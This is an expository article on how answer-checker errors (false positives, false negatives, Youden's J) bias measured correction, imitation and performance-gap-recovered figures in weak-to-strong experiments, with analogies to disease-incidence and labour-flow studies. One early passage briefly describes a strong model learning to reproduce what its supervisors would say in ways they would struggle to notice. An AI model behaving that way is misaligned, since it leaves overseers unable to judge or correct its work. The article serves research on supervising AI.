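# How answer-checker errors bias measured correction rates in weak-to-strong experiments with free-form answers

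## Weak-to-strong experiments, correction rates and answer checkers

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers train a capable AI model (the strong student) on answers from a less capable one (the weak supervisor), then measure how far the student surpasses the supervisor. The design stands in for the harder problem of how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge.

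Much of the interest is in the questions that the supervisor got wrong. Researchers count how often the student answers these correctly and how often it repeats the supervisor's mistake. When the answers are free-form (the model writes them out instead of picking from a list), a program or another model usually decides which are correct. This checker also makes mistakes, which affect both counts.

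### The design

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using language models from the GPT-4 family. They split a dataset in half and fine-tune a small model (that is, train it further on one task) on the correct labels of the first half. The small model then answers the questions in the second half, and they fine-tune a large model on those answers, including the mistakes. They also fine-tune a copy of the large model on correct labels to measure how well it could have done with good teaching. The accuracy of that copy is the ceiling. Finally, they store the small model's answers to the test questions, which are needed here because counting corrected mistakes requires both models' answers to the same question.

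A student could do better than its training labels if pretraining has already given it a good representation of the task, because the supervisor then only has to elicit that ability. But the training objective rewards the student for reproducing the labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, naive training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and no gain. They worry most about systematic errors that are easy to learn. A model trained on human judgements could learn to predict what a person would say even when its own best answer would be different, and its supervisors would have trouble noticing. Burns and colleagues also warn that their setup may understate this danger, because future models will probably be much better at predicting humans than today's large models are at predicting small ones.

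In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) call the repair of a teacher's errors "pseudolabel correction". Their bounds capture the idea that it happens when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without additional error. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including heavier regularisation of the student and stopping its training before it absorbs the teacher's errors. These explanations all concern which mistakes a student copies and which it does not, so a biased count of either directly affects the evidence for them. The experiment also remains widely used, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls the phenomenon a workhorse for studying imperfect supervision.

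Copying the supervisor counts as a failure only when a question has a right answer that is independent of the supervisor's answer, as a mathematics problem does. A choice between two chatbot replies arguably has no such answer, so a student that reproduces its supervisor's choices there might be doing exactly what its trainers want. The rates below require questions with a reference answer, which is the stored answer that the checker compares with each response.

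### Four cells and the rates built on them

Suppose for now that every verdict is right. Each test question then falls into one of four cells. The table shows invented counts for 1,000 questions.

| | Student correct | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor correct | $n_{11} = 540$ | $n_{10} = 60$ |
| Supervisor wrong | $n_{01} = 160$ | $n_{00} = 240$ |

The retention rate $r$ is the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gets right. The correction rate $c$ is the share of the supervisor's mistakes on which the student is right:

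$$r = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}} = \frac{540}{600} = 0.90, \qquad c = \frac{n_{01}}{n_{01}+n_{00}} = \frac{160}{400} = 0.40.$$

The imitation rate $m$ needs one more count, $n_{\text{same}}$, the number of questions on which the student gives the supervisor's own wrong answer:

$$m = \frac{n_{\text{same}}}{n_{01}+n_{00}}.$$

Write $s$ for the supervisor's accuracy (0.60 here), $a$ for the student's and $g$ for the ceiling. The student's accuracy is a weighted average of the two conditional rates, $a = sr + (1-s)c = 0.70$. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the headline measure of Burns and colleagues. It divides the student's gain over the supervisor by the gain of the same model trained on correct labels:

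$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a-s}{g-s} = \frac{(1-s)\,c - s\,(1-r)}{g-s}.$$

With a ceiling of 0.80, the PGR is 0.5. As the right-hand form shows, the student gains $(1-s)c$ in accuracy by correcting the supervisor's mistakes and loses $s(1-r)$ by getting wrong what the supervisor had right. PGR reflects only the net change. A second student with $r = 1$ and $c = 0.25$ would also reach an accuracy of 0.70 and a PGR of 0.5, but it would have corrected only 100 mistakes, compared with the first student's 160. Measuring correction therefore requires the bottom row of the table.

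Burns and colleagues measure student–supervisor agreement, the fraction of test inputs on which the two models make the same prediction, both on all inputs and on those where the supervisor is wrong. If each question has one correct answer, overall agreement equals $sr + (1-s)m$, where $s$ is the supervisor's accuracy and $r$ and $m$ are the rates at which the student agrees with the supervisor when it is right and when it is wrong. This cannot exceed $s + (1-s)m$, so agreement can be higher than the supervisor's accuracy only if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors, as the students in their naive training runs did.

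### Three outcomes for each supervisor mistake

In a two-option task, the correction rate $c$ determines the second measure of agreement, $m$. If the supervisor wrongly said "yes" and the student is also wrong, the student said "yes" too, so $m = 1 - c$. Burns and colleagues turned all 22 of their language datasets into two-option tasks. They split multiple-choice questions into separate items, each about whether one candidate answer is correct. In their chess task, however, the model had to write out a move. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, still described existing work as focused on simple tasks like binary classification, and studied generated sequences of actions instead.

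Once the student writes its own answer it can be wrong in a new way. Each supervisor mistake now has three possible outcomes, and if $d$ is the share on which the student gives a different wrong answer, then

$$c + m + d = 1.$$

Of the 400 supervisor mistakes in the table, the student might correct 160, copy 140 and give a different wrong answer to the other 100, so $c = 0.40$, $m = 0.35$ and $d = 0.25$. We can no longer calculate $m$ from $c$ alone. A training method could reduce the copied answers from 140 to 80 by turning 60 of them into different wrong answers, without changing the correction rate or PGR.

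Chance also raises correction rates more in two-option tasks than in free-form ones. A student that ignored its supervisor and guessed at random would correct half of the supervisor's mistakes in a balanced two-option task, but almost none where the answer is an arbitrary expression. A correction rate of 0.4 therefore means different things in the two settings, and comparing the rates directly is a mistake.

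Finally, to measure imitation with free-form answers, the checker must compare the student's answer with the supervisor's, as well as comparing each with the reference. Suppose the reference is 0.5, the supervisor wrote 3/4 and the student wrote 0.75. Comparing each answer with the reference shows that both are wrong, but not that they are the same wrong answer.

### What a checker does

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes a checker as a program that extracts part of the response, normalises it, and compares it with the reference under some notion of equivalence. Errors can occur at each of these steps.

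Extraction finds the final answer in a response that may be pages long. Mathematical prompts commonly ask for the answer inside a LaTeX "box" (LaTeX is the standard markup for typesetting formulas), and the program looks for the last box. Checkers differ in how they treat a response without one. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) describes a checker that then accepts only an explicit phrase announcing the final answer. It does not fall back to the last number in the text, because a number from the working can match the reference and make a wrong response look right. Under the rules in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a response with no box counts as wrong.

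Normalisation removes meaningless differences in units, currency signs, digit separators and the typesetting commands used for fractions. The checker then compares the answer with the reference in one of three broad ways, which can be illustrated with an answer of 1/2 and a reference of 0.5.

**Exact match** accepts an answer only if its normalised string is identical to the reference's. The rule for the MATH benchmark in *Auditing the Judge* is close to this. Normalisation converts `\dfrac{1}{2}`, `\frac12` and `\frac{1}{2}` to one form, but that form still differs from the string "0.5". The rule compares decimal values only when both sides are plain numerals, which a fraction is not, so the checker rejects the answer when one side is the fraction and the other is "0.5". *PoTRE* (2026) reports the same rejection of 7/5 against a reference of 1.4.

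**Symbolic equivalence** checking tests whether two expressions have the same value. In the *Entropy Regularization* procedure, 1/2 and 0.5 fail to match as strings and go on to a numerical test. If both parse as real numbers, the program compares them within a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and accepts. If the fraction does not parse, a computer algebra system subtracts one expression from the other, simplifies the result to zero and accepts. The algebra step has a five-second limit because some model outputs take very long to simplify. Xin therefore separates rejections from cases where a checker crashes or times out and returns no verdict. An experiment that needs a yes or no for every question has to score those cases too, and marking them incorrect adds to the wrongly rejected answers.

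Looser matching rules recover more correct answers but can also accept wrong ones. To allow for percentages, the matching procedure in *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) also treats $x$, $x/100$ and $100x$ as equivalent. With a reference of 0.5, it accepts a student's answer of 50, meant as a percentage. It would also accept 0.005 from a student who misplaced the decimal point by two places.

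**A model judge** is a language model that reads the answer and the reference and gives a verdict. The judge in *Sherpa* (2026) receives the task, the reference and the extracted answer, and returns true or false. It is instructed to mark the answer correct only if the two are mathematically equivalent and to ignore superficial differences of notation. Such a judge should accept 1/2 for 0.5, and the judge in *PoTRE* did accept 7/5 for 1.4. But the verdict is a model's prediction, and no step computes the difference between the two values. A model judge can therefore fail in ways that a string comparison cannot. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a judge accepted an empty box when the reference was −50.

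Some disagreements between checkers are about the standard for a correct answer. *PoTRE* counts exact match as wrong for rejecting "Aspergillosis" when the reference was "Fungal infection", because the answer was right and more specific. Another examiner might want the general category. Even 1/2 is arguably wrong if the question asked for a decimal. A checker's errors can be identified only after someone has decided what counts as correct.

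### False positives, false negatives and J

Given such a standard, two conditional probabilities describe the checker. The false positive rate $\alpha$ is the probability that it accepts an answer, given that the answer is incorrect. The false negative rate $\beta$ is the probability that it rejects an answer, given that the answer is correct. Their combination

$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

is Youden's index, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes as a checker's net discriminative power. A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that accepts everything has $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and so $J = 0$, and the same value goes to one that rejects everything or decides by coin toss. With $J$ below zero, researchers would do better to reverse the verdicts.

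The reason $J$ keeps turning up is a short calculation. If a share $p$ of a model's answers are correct, the checker accepts the share

$$p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha = \alpha + Jp.$$

Cai and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for training rewards. Measured accuracy is a linear function of true accuracy, with slope $J$ and intercept $\alpha$. Two checkers with the same $J$ can bias measured accuracy in opposite directions. For a model that is right 70% of the time, measured accuracy is 73% when $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, but 63% when $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

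The formula assumes that $\alpha$ is the same for every incorrect answer and $\beta$ is the same for every correct one. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real errors depend on content and format. It is safer to treat both rates as specific to a checker and the set of answers it checks. For example, a rule that handles whole numbers perfectly may have a $\beta$ near zero on school arithmetic and a large one on algebra.

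### Three quantities under one name

Published figures for "false negatives" refer to three quantities. All three have the same numerator, the number of correct answers that the checker rejected, but their denominators differ. The denominator for $\beta$ is all correct answers, while some sources use all *rejected* answers and some use all answers. The next table shows a checker with $\beta = 0.10$ and no false positives, applied to a strong and a weak model.

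| 1,000 answers each | Strong model, 800 correct | Weak model, 200 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 80 | 20 |
| $\beta$ (share of correct answers) | 10% | 10% |
| Share of rejected answers | 80/280 = 28.6% | 20/820 = 2.4% |
| Share of all answers | 8% | 2% |

The checker behaves identically in both columns, and only $\beta$ reflects that.

The most widely repeated figure for false negatives comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues had two language models re-examine 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked incorrect, and found that 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. This is a share of rejected answers, but the abstract reports false negatives in over 38% of model-generated responses. Cai and colleagues describe the finding accurately in their text but present 38% as a false negative rate in a figure caption, and Xin also repeats it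 as one. The actual false negative rate, $\beta$, was probably far lower. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in all. If nearly all of these contained a boxed answer, the checker accepted about three-quarters of a million, and $\beta$ was roughly 10%.

By contrast, the share of all answers that are false negatives can understate $\beta$ but never overstate it. In an appendix, Cai and colleagues report 52 false negatives among 500 answers for a rule-based checker, and they correctly label the resulting 10.4% a marginal rate. If 300 of the 500 answers were correct, $\beta$ was 17%. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists this 10.4% alongside the 38.5% and figures for recall, although only recall, which equals $1-\beta$, converts directly into $\beta$.

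This mistake can greatly inflate $J$. For a model judge on the same benchmark, Cai and colleagues count 81 false negatives and 168 false positives in 500 answers, or 16.2% and 33.6%. Putting those percentages into the formula for $J$ gives a respectable 0.50. But the false negatives should be divided by the number of correct answers and the false positives by the number of incorrect ones. However the 500 answers split between correct and incorrect, $J$ is then at most 0.04, so the judge's verdicts on them were almost useless.

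Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, can similarly be confused with a measure of the false-positive rate $\alpha$. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports precision above 99% for rule-based checkers, but this does not imply an $\alpha$ below 1%. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and $\beta$ is 0.10, an $\alpha$ of 8% still yields a precision of 99%, because only 100 answers are incorrect.

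The right quantities for working out how a checker distorts the correction rate are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because the shares in the other two rows of the table change with the model's accuracy. However, the share of rejected answers that are correct has one direct use in a weak-to-strong experiment. When computed on the supervisor's answers, it is the fraction of the supervisor's apparent mistakes that were actually correct.

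## How independent checker errors change the correction rate

A measured correction rate depends on two checker verdicts per question. The verdict on the supervisor's answer determines whether the question counts as a supervisor mistake, and the verdict on the student's answer determines whether that mistake counts as corrected. An error in either verdict can change the rate, though the size and even the direction of the change can differ. A checker that rejects correct answers makes both models look less accurate, but it often makes the student look better at correcting mistakes.

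Suppose the checker's errors on the two models are independent, meaning that once we know whether each answer is correct, the verdict on the supervisor's answer does not help predict the verdict on the student's. Real checkers often break this assumption, for instance by rejecting the same notation from both models, but it is the simplest case and gives exact formulas.

### From the true rate to the measured one

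As before, $s$ is the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the correction rate and $r$ the retention rate. The checker may have different error rates on the two models' answers, so we use $\alpha_W$ and $\beta_W$ for its error rates on the weak supervisor's answers and $\alpha_S$ and $\beta_S$ for those on the strong student's.

A question enters the denominator of the correction rate when the checker rejects the supervisor's answer. Some of these answers were correct and the checker made a false negative, which happens on a share $s\beta_W$ of all questions. On the others the supervisor was wrong and the checker noticed, which happens on a share $(1-s)(1-\alpha_W)$. Among rejected supervisor answers, the share that were really correct is therefore

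$$\varphi = \frac{s\,\beta_W}{s\,\beta_W + (1-s)(1-\alpha_W)}.$$

These are the spurious errors. The student has nothing to correct on them, because the supervisor was right.

The student is right with probability $c$ on the real errors and $r$ on the spurious ones, where $r$ is usually much higher. Using $r$ here requires independence, because the wrongly rejected answers must be a random draw from the supervisor's correct ones. The student's true accuracy across all the rejected questions is therefore $(1-\varphi)c + \varphi r$.

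The checker then marks the student's answers. A model with true accuracy $x$ has a measured accuracy of $\alpha + Jx$, an identity that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also derive for model judges. Applying it to the rejected questions gives the measured correction rate:

$$c' = \alpha_S + J_S\big[(1-\varphi)\,c + \varphi\, r\big].$$

So the measured rate mixes correction with retention, and $\varphi$ sets the proportions. With $\alpha_W = 0.02$ and $\beta_W = 0.10$, spurious errors make up 4% of a supervisor's apparent mistakes at 30% accuracy, 13% at 60%, 48% at 90% and 66% at 95%. The share rises even though the checker's error rates stay the same, because a more accurate supervisor gives the checker more correct answers to reject wrongly and makes fewer real mistakes.

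Values of this size do occur. The 38.5% that Xu and colleagues report in *TinyV* is a measured $\varphi$ for one model and one rule-based checker, and the share was above half for problems from one source, CN_K12. If 38.5% of a supervisor's rejected answers were spurious errors, a student with $c = 0.30$ and $r = 0.90$ would answer 53% of the corresponding questions correctly, even if the checker made no errors on the student's own answers.

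### Four kinds of error

In each row of the next table, one error rate is 10% and the other three are zero. The true correction rate is 0.30 and the retention rate is 0.90 in every row.

| Checker error | What it does to the count | Measured rate, $s = 0.60$ | Measured rate, $s = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative on the supervisor | Adds a spurious error to the denominator | 0.38 | 0.58 |
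| False positive on the supervisor | Removes a real error from the denominator | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| False negative on the student | Hides a correction | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| False positive on the student | Invents a correction | 0.37 | 0.37 |

False negatives on the supervisor's answers have the largest effect. Each one adds a question to the denominator of the correction rate and, nine times out of ten, to the numerator too, because the student is usually right when the supervisor is. The supervisor's accuracy matters only in the row for these errors.

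False positives on the supervisor do not change the measured correction rate if they are the checker's only errors. They shrink the sample by removing a random tenth of the supervisor's real mistakes, but the student corrected 30% of both the removed mistakes and the remaining ones. If the checker also makes false negatives on the supervisor, the false positives raise the rate slightly, because correct answers wrongly marked as mistakes then make up a larger share of the sample. The result for false positives alone depends on the assumption that checker errors are independent. A lenient checker probably accepts near misses more readily than absurd answers, and a student might find near misses easier to correct.

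On the student's answers, a false negative rate of 10% hides a tenth of the corrections, and a false positive rate of 10% turns a tenth of the 70 failures per hundred into apparent corrections. If a checker's $J_S$ is near zero, as it was for the model judge that Cai and colleagues tested, the measured rate is close to $\alpha_S$ regardless of the true correction rate.

### When false negatives raise the measured rate

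False negatives thus raise the measured correction rate when they fall on the supervisor's answers and lower it when they fall on the student's. A simple condition determines which effect is larger when the checker makes no false positives and has the same false negative rate $\beta$ on both models. This is a realistic case for rule-based checkers; the one that Cai and colleagues examined made no false positives.

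With $\alpha_W = \alpha_S = 0$ and $\beta_W = \beta_S = \beta$, the formula becomes

$$c' = (1-\beta)\,\frac{(1-s)\,c + s\beta r}{(1-s) + s\beta}.$$

The measured rate exceeds the true one when

$$(1-\beta)\big[(1-s)\,c + s\beta r\big] > c\,\big[(1-s) + s\beta\big].$$

Subtracting $(1-s)c$ from both sides leaves

$$s\beta r(1-\beta) - \beta(1-s)\,c > s\beta c.$$

Every term contains $\beta$. Dividing by it and moving the terms in $c$ to the right gives $s\,r\,(1-\beta) > sc + (1-s)c$, and the right-hand side is simply $c$. For any $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1, false negatives therefore raise the measured correction rate exactly when

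$$s\,r\,(1-\beta) > c.$$

The product $sr$ is the share of all questions that both models get right. The measured correction rate is too high whenever this share, multiplied by $1-\beta$, is larger than the true correction rate $c$. With $c = 0.30$, $r = 0.90$ and $\beta = 0.10$, this happens when the supervisor is right on more than 37% of questions. A very weak supervisor can fall below that threshold on hard problems. If the supervisor solves 20% of the questions, both models are right on 18%, and the measured rate is too low.

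For small $\beta$ the size of the bias is approximately

$$c' - c \approx \beta\,\frac{sr - c}{1-s}.$$

The denominator $1-s$ is the supervisor's true error rate, so checker errors inflate the measured correction rate more when the supervisor is more accurate. The first percentage point of $\beta$ adds about 0.6 percentage points to the measured rate at $s = 0.60$ and about 5 at $s = 0.90$. The approximation soon overstates the effect as $\beta$ grows, because spurious errors add to the denominator as well as the numerator. At $s = 0.90$, the exact measured rate is 0.35 when $\beta$ is 1%, 0.46 at 5% and 0.53 at 10%. It peaks at about 0.55 when $\beta$ is between 15% and 20%, then declines as more hidden corrections offset the spurious ones. Reducing a checker's $\beta$ from 20% to 10% would therefore barely change the measured rate, and researchers might wrongly conclude that checker errors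 did not matter.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

The checker now makes both kinds of error, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.10$ for both models. The student again corrects 30% of the supervisor's real mistakes and retains 90% of the supervisor's correct answers. The table shows the results for 1,000 questions with a supervisor that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time. The counts are expected values, so some are fractions.

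| | $s = 0.60$ | $s = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervisor correct** | 600 | 900 |
| Accepted | 540 | 810 |
| Rejected (spurious errors) | 60 | 90 |
| Spurious errors, student right | 54 | 81 |
| Spurious errors, student wrong | 6 | 9 |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 400 | 100 |
| Accepted by mistake | 8 | 2 |
| Rejected (real errors) | 392 | 98 |
| Real errors, student right | 117.6 | 29.4 |
| Real errors, student wrong | 274.4 | 68.6 |
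| **All rejected supervisor answers** | 452 | 188 |
| Student right | 171.6 | 110.4 |
| Student right and accepted (90%) | 154.44 | 99.36 |
| Student wrong | 280.4 | 77.6 |
| Student wrong and accepted (2%) | 5.61 | 1.55 |
| **Measured corrections** | 160.05 | 100.91 |
| **Measured correction rate** | 0.354 | 0.537 |

The true rate is 0.30 in both columns. The measured rate is 0.35 with the weaker supervisor and 0.54 with the stronger one.

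Only about 26 of the 101 measured corrections in the right-hand column are genuine. About 73 are answers to questions that the supervisor had already got right, and another one or two are wrong student answers that the checker accepted on questions the supervisor really missed. With the weaker supervisor, about 106 of the 160 measured corrections are genuine.

The right-hand column describes an unsuccessful student. It gains 30 questions and loses 90, so its accuracy is 84%, compared with the supervisor's 90%. Successful training would more plausibly produce a student that retained 98% of the supervisor's correct answers and had an accuracy of 91%. Its measured correction rate would be even higher, at 0.57, because the measured rate increases with $r$.

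The supervisor's false negative rate matters most. At $s = 0.90$, the measured correction rate would be 0.37 if $\beta_W = 0.02$ and $\beta_S = 0.08$, but 0.58 if $\beta_W = 0.10$ and $\beta_S = 0.02$. Someone who has time to improve the marking of only one model's answers should usually choose the supervisor's.

### The same problem in disease studies

Epidemiologists face this two-stage problem when they estimate how often healthy animals fall ill. They test a herd, set aside the animals that test positive, and test the rest again later. If the first test misses a sick animal, it stays in the group at risk, and if the second test then detects the illness, the animal counts as a new case even though it was sick all along. This false new case corresponds to a spurious error that the student appears to correct.

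Haine, Dohoo and Dufour (2018), in *Selection and Misclassification Biases in Longitudinal Studies*, simulated studies in which the same imperfect test both selects the animals at risk and identifies the new cases. They generated 1,000 cohorts of 1,000 animals for six combinations of prevalence (5% or 20% of animals sick at the start) and incidence (0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 new cases per animal per month). The two tests came one month apart, and no animal recovered in between. Sensitivity, the probability that the test detects a sick animal, ranged from 0.7 to 1. Specificity, the probability that it clears a healthy one, ranged from 0.8 to 1. They calculated incidence with errors in both tests, only in the first, and only in the second.

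Their prevalence corresponds to $s$, incidence to $c$, sensitivity to $1-\beta$, and specificity to $1-\alpha$. Since no animal recovers, $r = 1$.

In one of Haine and colleagues' cases, with 5% prevalence, a true incidence of 0.10 is measured as 0.22. Several tests produce this result, including one with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.87, and one with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.845. The formula for $c'$ agrees with the simulation, giving 0.217 for the first test and 0.218 for the second. In another case, a true incidence of 0.01 is measured as 0.02 even though the test has perfect specificity and a sensitivity of 0.955. Haine and colleagues give the prevalence for this case as 5%, but the formula gives 0.012 at 5% prevalence and 0.020 at 20%, so the stated prevalence is probably a slip.

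Haine and colleagues mainly conclude that specificity matters more than sensitivity, and that errors in detecting new cases cause far more bias than errors in choosing who is at risk. Vergne and Drewe (2019), in *Quantifying and Addressing Bias Associated With Imperfect Observation Processes in Epidemiological Studies*, likewise say that the bias depends mainly on specificity and disease frequency. Applying the advice about specificity to weak-to-strong experiments would be a mistake. It holds because most of the simulated animals were healthy at the start, so the first test had few sick ones to miss, and Haine and colleagues say that a very high prevalence would change the result.

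When the supervisor is right on most questions (the high-prevalence case), a checker's false negatives are a larger concern than its false positives. With the worked example's $c$ and $r$, a checker with a $\beta$ of 10% on both models and no false positives changes the measured rate from 0.30 to 0.27 if the supervisor is right on 5% of questions, but to 0.53 if it is right on 90%. A checker with an $\alpha$ of 10% and no false negatives changes the rate to 0.37 in both cases.

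### Comparing students and supervisors

Researchers usually measure correction rates to learn whether one training method corrects more mistakes than another, or whether correction becomes easier as the supervisor improves. The bias from checker errors is not constant, so they can't assume it cancels out in these comparisons.

Burns and colleagues trained students on labels from supervisors of many sizes. If students in a free-form version of that design always corrected 30% of the real mistakes and retained 90% of the correct answers, the checker from the worked example would produce a measured correction rate of 0.31 for a supervisor with 30% accuracy, 0.35 at 60% and 0.54 at 90%. Checker errors alone would make students appear to correct a larger share of the mistakes of better supervisors.

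Checker errors distort comparisons between students of a single supervisor in a different way. A change in the true correction rate changes the measured rate by only $J_S(1-\varphi)$ times as much, a factor of 0.76 at $s = 0.60$ and 0.46 at $s = 0.90$. If one student corrects 30% of real mistakes and another corrects 15%, with the same retention rate, their measured rates under the 90% supervisor are 0.54 and 0.47. The first student therefore appears to correct only about 15% more mistakes than the second, although it actually corrects twice as many.

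Haine and colleagues added an exposure that tripled the risk of disease and found the corresponding effect, with test errors moving the measured risk ratio towards 1. They warn that, at 20% prevalence, a study using a test with sensitivity or specificity below 0.95 would have very little power to detect any association. Adding questions does not remove the bias, because the added questions contain the same share of spurious errors.

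Checker errors can even reverse the ranking of two methods. A change in retention enters the measured correction rate with weight $J_S\varphi$, which is 0.42 at $s = 0.90$, nearly as large as the weight on correction. Consider a second student that departs from its supervisor more often than the one in the worked example, correcting 35% of the mistakes but retaining only 80% of the correct answers. Its measured correction rate is 0.52, lower than the first student's 0.54. This matters for methods designed to make students disagree with their supervisors, since they may well raise $c$ and lower $r$ together.

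### Flows and totals

The correction rate is sensitive to checker errors because it counts questions on which the two verdicts differ. Labour economists have long had the same problem. The US Current Population Survey classifies people as employed, unemployed or outside the labour force, and interviewers question many of them again the following month. When an interviewer misclassifies someone one month but not the next, that person appears to have changed status.

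Poterba and Summers (1986), in *Reporting Errors and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimated how often this happened from 25,314 reinterviews, in which interviewers contacted people again about a week later and asked about the same week as before. About 16% of those first recorded as unemployed were outside the labour force according to the reinterview. In the ordinary monthly data, the corresponding rate from one month to the next was about 21%, so much of the apparent movement was probably error. Adjusting for the errors reduced the estimated number of monthly transitions from 12.60 million to 5.20 million, but raised the estimated number of unemployed people only from about 7.3 million to 7.5 million.

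Their model also assumes independent errors, and its two-state version describes the whole weak-to-strong table. Let $N$ be the table of true counts, with rows for the supervisor (correct, wrong) and columns for the student. The expected measured table is

$$N' = Q_W^{\top} N\, Q_S, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1-\beta & \beta \\ \alpha & 1-\alpha \end{pmatrix},$$

where each $Q$ contains the error rates for one model. The measured correction rate comes from the bottom row of $N'$ and the measured retention rate from the top row.

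For the 60% supervisor in the worked example, the measured retention rate is 0.80, but the true rate is 0.90. The student appears to lose more of the supervisor's correct answers, and to correct more of the supervisor's mistakes, than it actually did. Exactly one of the two models is correct on 180 questions, but the checker marks exactly one correct on 267.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, demonstrated such false movement where the true change was zero by design. They ran an untrained language model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking its most probable output each time. Between the two runs, the model had apparently learned to solve 6 problems and forgotten how to solve 9. The main source of noise was the way the server processes requests in batches. In a separate test, sending the requests one at a time reduced the number of changed verdicts from 16 to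 4. This noise did not come from the checker, but the same arithmetic applies, because the comparison again subtracts one noisy measurement from another. They chose a checker that does not fall back on the last number in a response, arguing that random grading errors damage a count of transitions far more than uniform strictness does.

The formula for $c'$ indicates how large such phantom corrections could be in a weak-to-strong experiment. Take a student that is right on exactly the same questions as its supervisor, so that $c = 0$ and $r = 1$. If the checker's errors on the two models are independent, with $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the measured correction rate is 0.14 for a supervisor with 60% accuracy and 0.44 for one with 90%. (A student that copied the supervisor's answers word for word would not produce this result with a deterministic checker, since identical text would receive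 identical verdicts.)

### Why PGR can survive

Performance gap recovered uses only the total accuracies of the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. If the checker has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all three, each measured accuracy is $\alpha$ plus $J$ times the true one, and

$$\text{PGR}' = \frac{(\alpha + Ja) - (\alpha + Js)}{(\alpha + Jg) - (\alpha + Js)} = \frac{J(a-s)}{J(g-s)} = \text{PGR},$$

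provided that $J$ is not zero. Subtraction removes $\alpha$ and division removes $J$. The argument never compares two verdicts on one question, so it does not need independence.

In the worked example, the 60% supervisor's student has an accuracy of 0.66. With a ceiling of 0.80, the true PGR is 0.30. The measured accuracies are 0.548 for the supervisor, 0.601 for the student and 0.724 for the ceiling, all too low. Lee and colleagues show that measured accuracy is too low whenever true accuracy exceeds $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.17 for this checker. The ratio of the measured gaps is still 0.30, so the checker errors that inflate the correction rate don't bias PGR, at least on a large test set. On a small test set, PGR becomes noisier because $J$ shrinks the gaps between the models while the sampling error stays about as large.

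Equal error rates are hard to achieve, however. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that a rule-based checker recognised 92% of the correct answers from two DeepSeek models trained to reason at length, a smaller share than it recognised from weaker models. The paper's explanation is that only capable models solve the harder questions, and the rules often misjudge the complicated answers to those questions. A checker can therefore have a higher $\beta$ on a stronger model even if it judges each answer the same way regardless of which model wrote it.

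Suppose that the student and the ceiling model share a false negative rate that is higher than the supervisor's by $\delta$, with $\alpha$ the same for all three. This lowers the student's measured accuracy by a further $\delta a$ and the ceiling's by $\delta g$:

$$\text{PGR}' = \frac{J_W(a-s) - \delta a}{J_W(g-s) - \delta g}.$$

Both gaps shrink, but the student's gap shrinks by a larger fraction, so PGR falls. This happens because $a/(a-s)$ is greater than $g/(g-s)$ when the student is below the ceiling. The next table shows this with the accuracies above and $\alpha = 0.02$ throughout, and includes cases where only the ceiling model differs.

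| $\beta$ for supervisor, student, ceiling | Measured accuracies | Measured PGR (true value 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.548, 0.601, 0.724 | 0.30 |
| 2%, 8%, 8% | 0.596, 0.614, 0.740 | 0.13 |
| 10%, 10%, 14% | 0.548, 0.601, 0.692 | 0.37 |
| 10%, 10%, 2% | 0.548, 0.601, 0.788 | 0.22 |

A difference of six percentage points in $\beta$ removes more than half of the measured PGR. A difference of about nine points would remove all of it, and the student would appear no better than its supervisor. The loss is so large because the true gain is only six points of accuracy, while the extra false negatives apply to all of the student's correct answers.

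It is unclear which row a real experiment resembles. Stronger models solve harder questions, which suggests the second row. But a student fine-tuned on its supervisor's answers may also learn to write fractions and units as the supervisor does, which would bring their false negative rates closer together. The ceiling model trains on correct labels, and if those are written like the reference answers, the checker may reject fewer of its correct answers than of the supervisor's or the student's. This would match the last row, where PGR is too low because the gap to the ceiling is overestimated.

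A model judge's error rates can differ enough between two models' answers to change the sign of a comparison. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 12.7 points behind according to Mistral Large's raw verdicts and 11.5 points behind according to Gemma 4 31B's. Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.18 and 0.53. If Qwen had been the supervisor and Gemma 3 the student, a real improvement would have produced a negative PGR.

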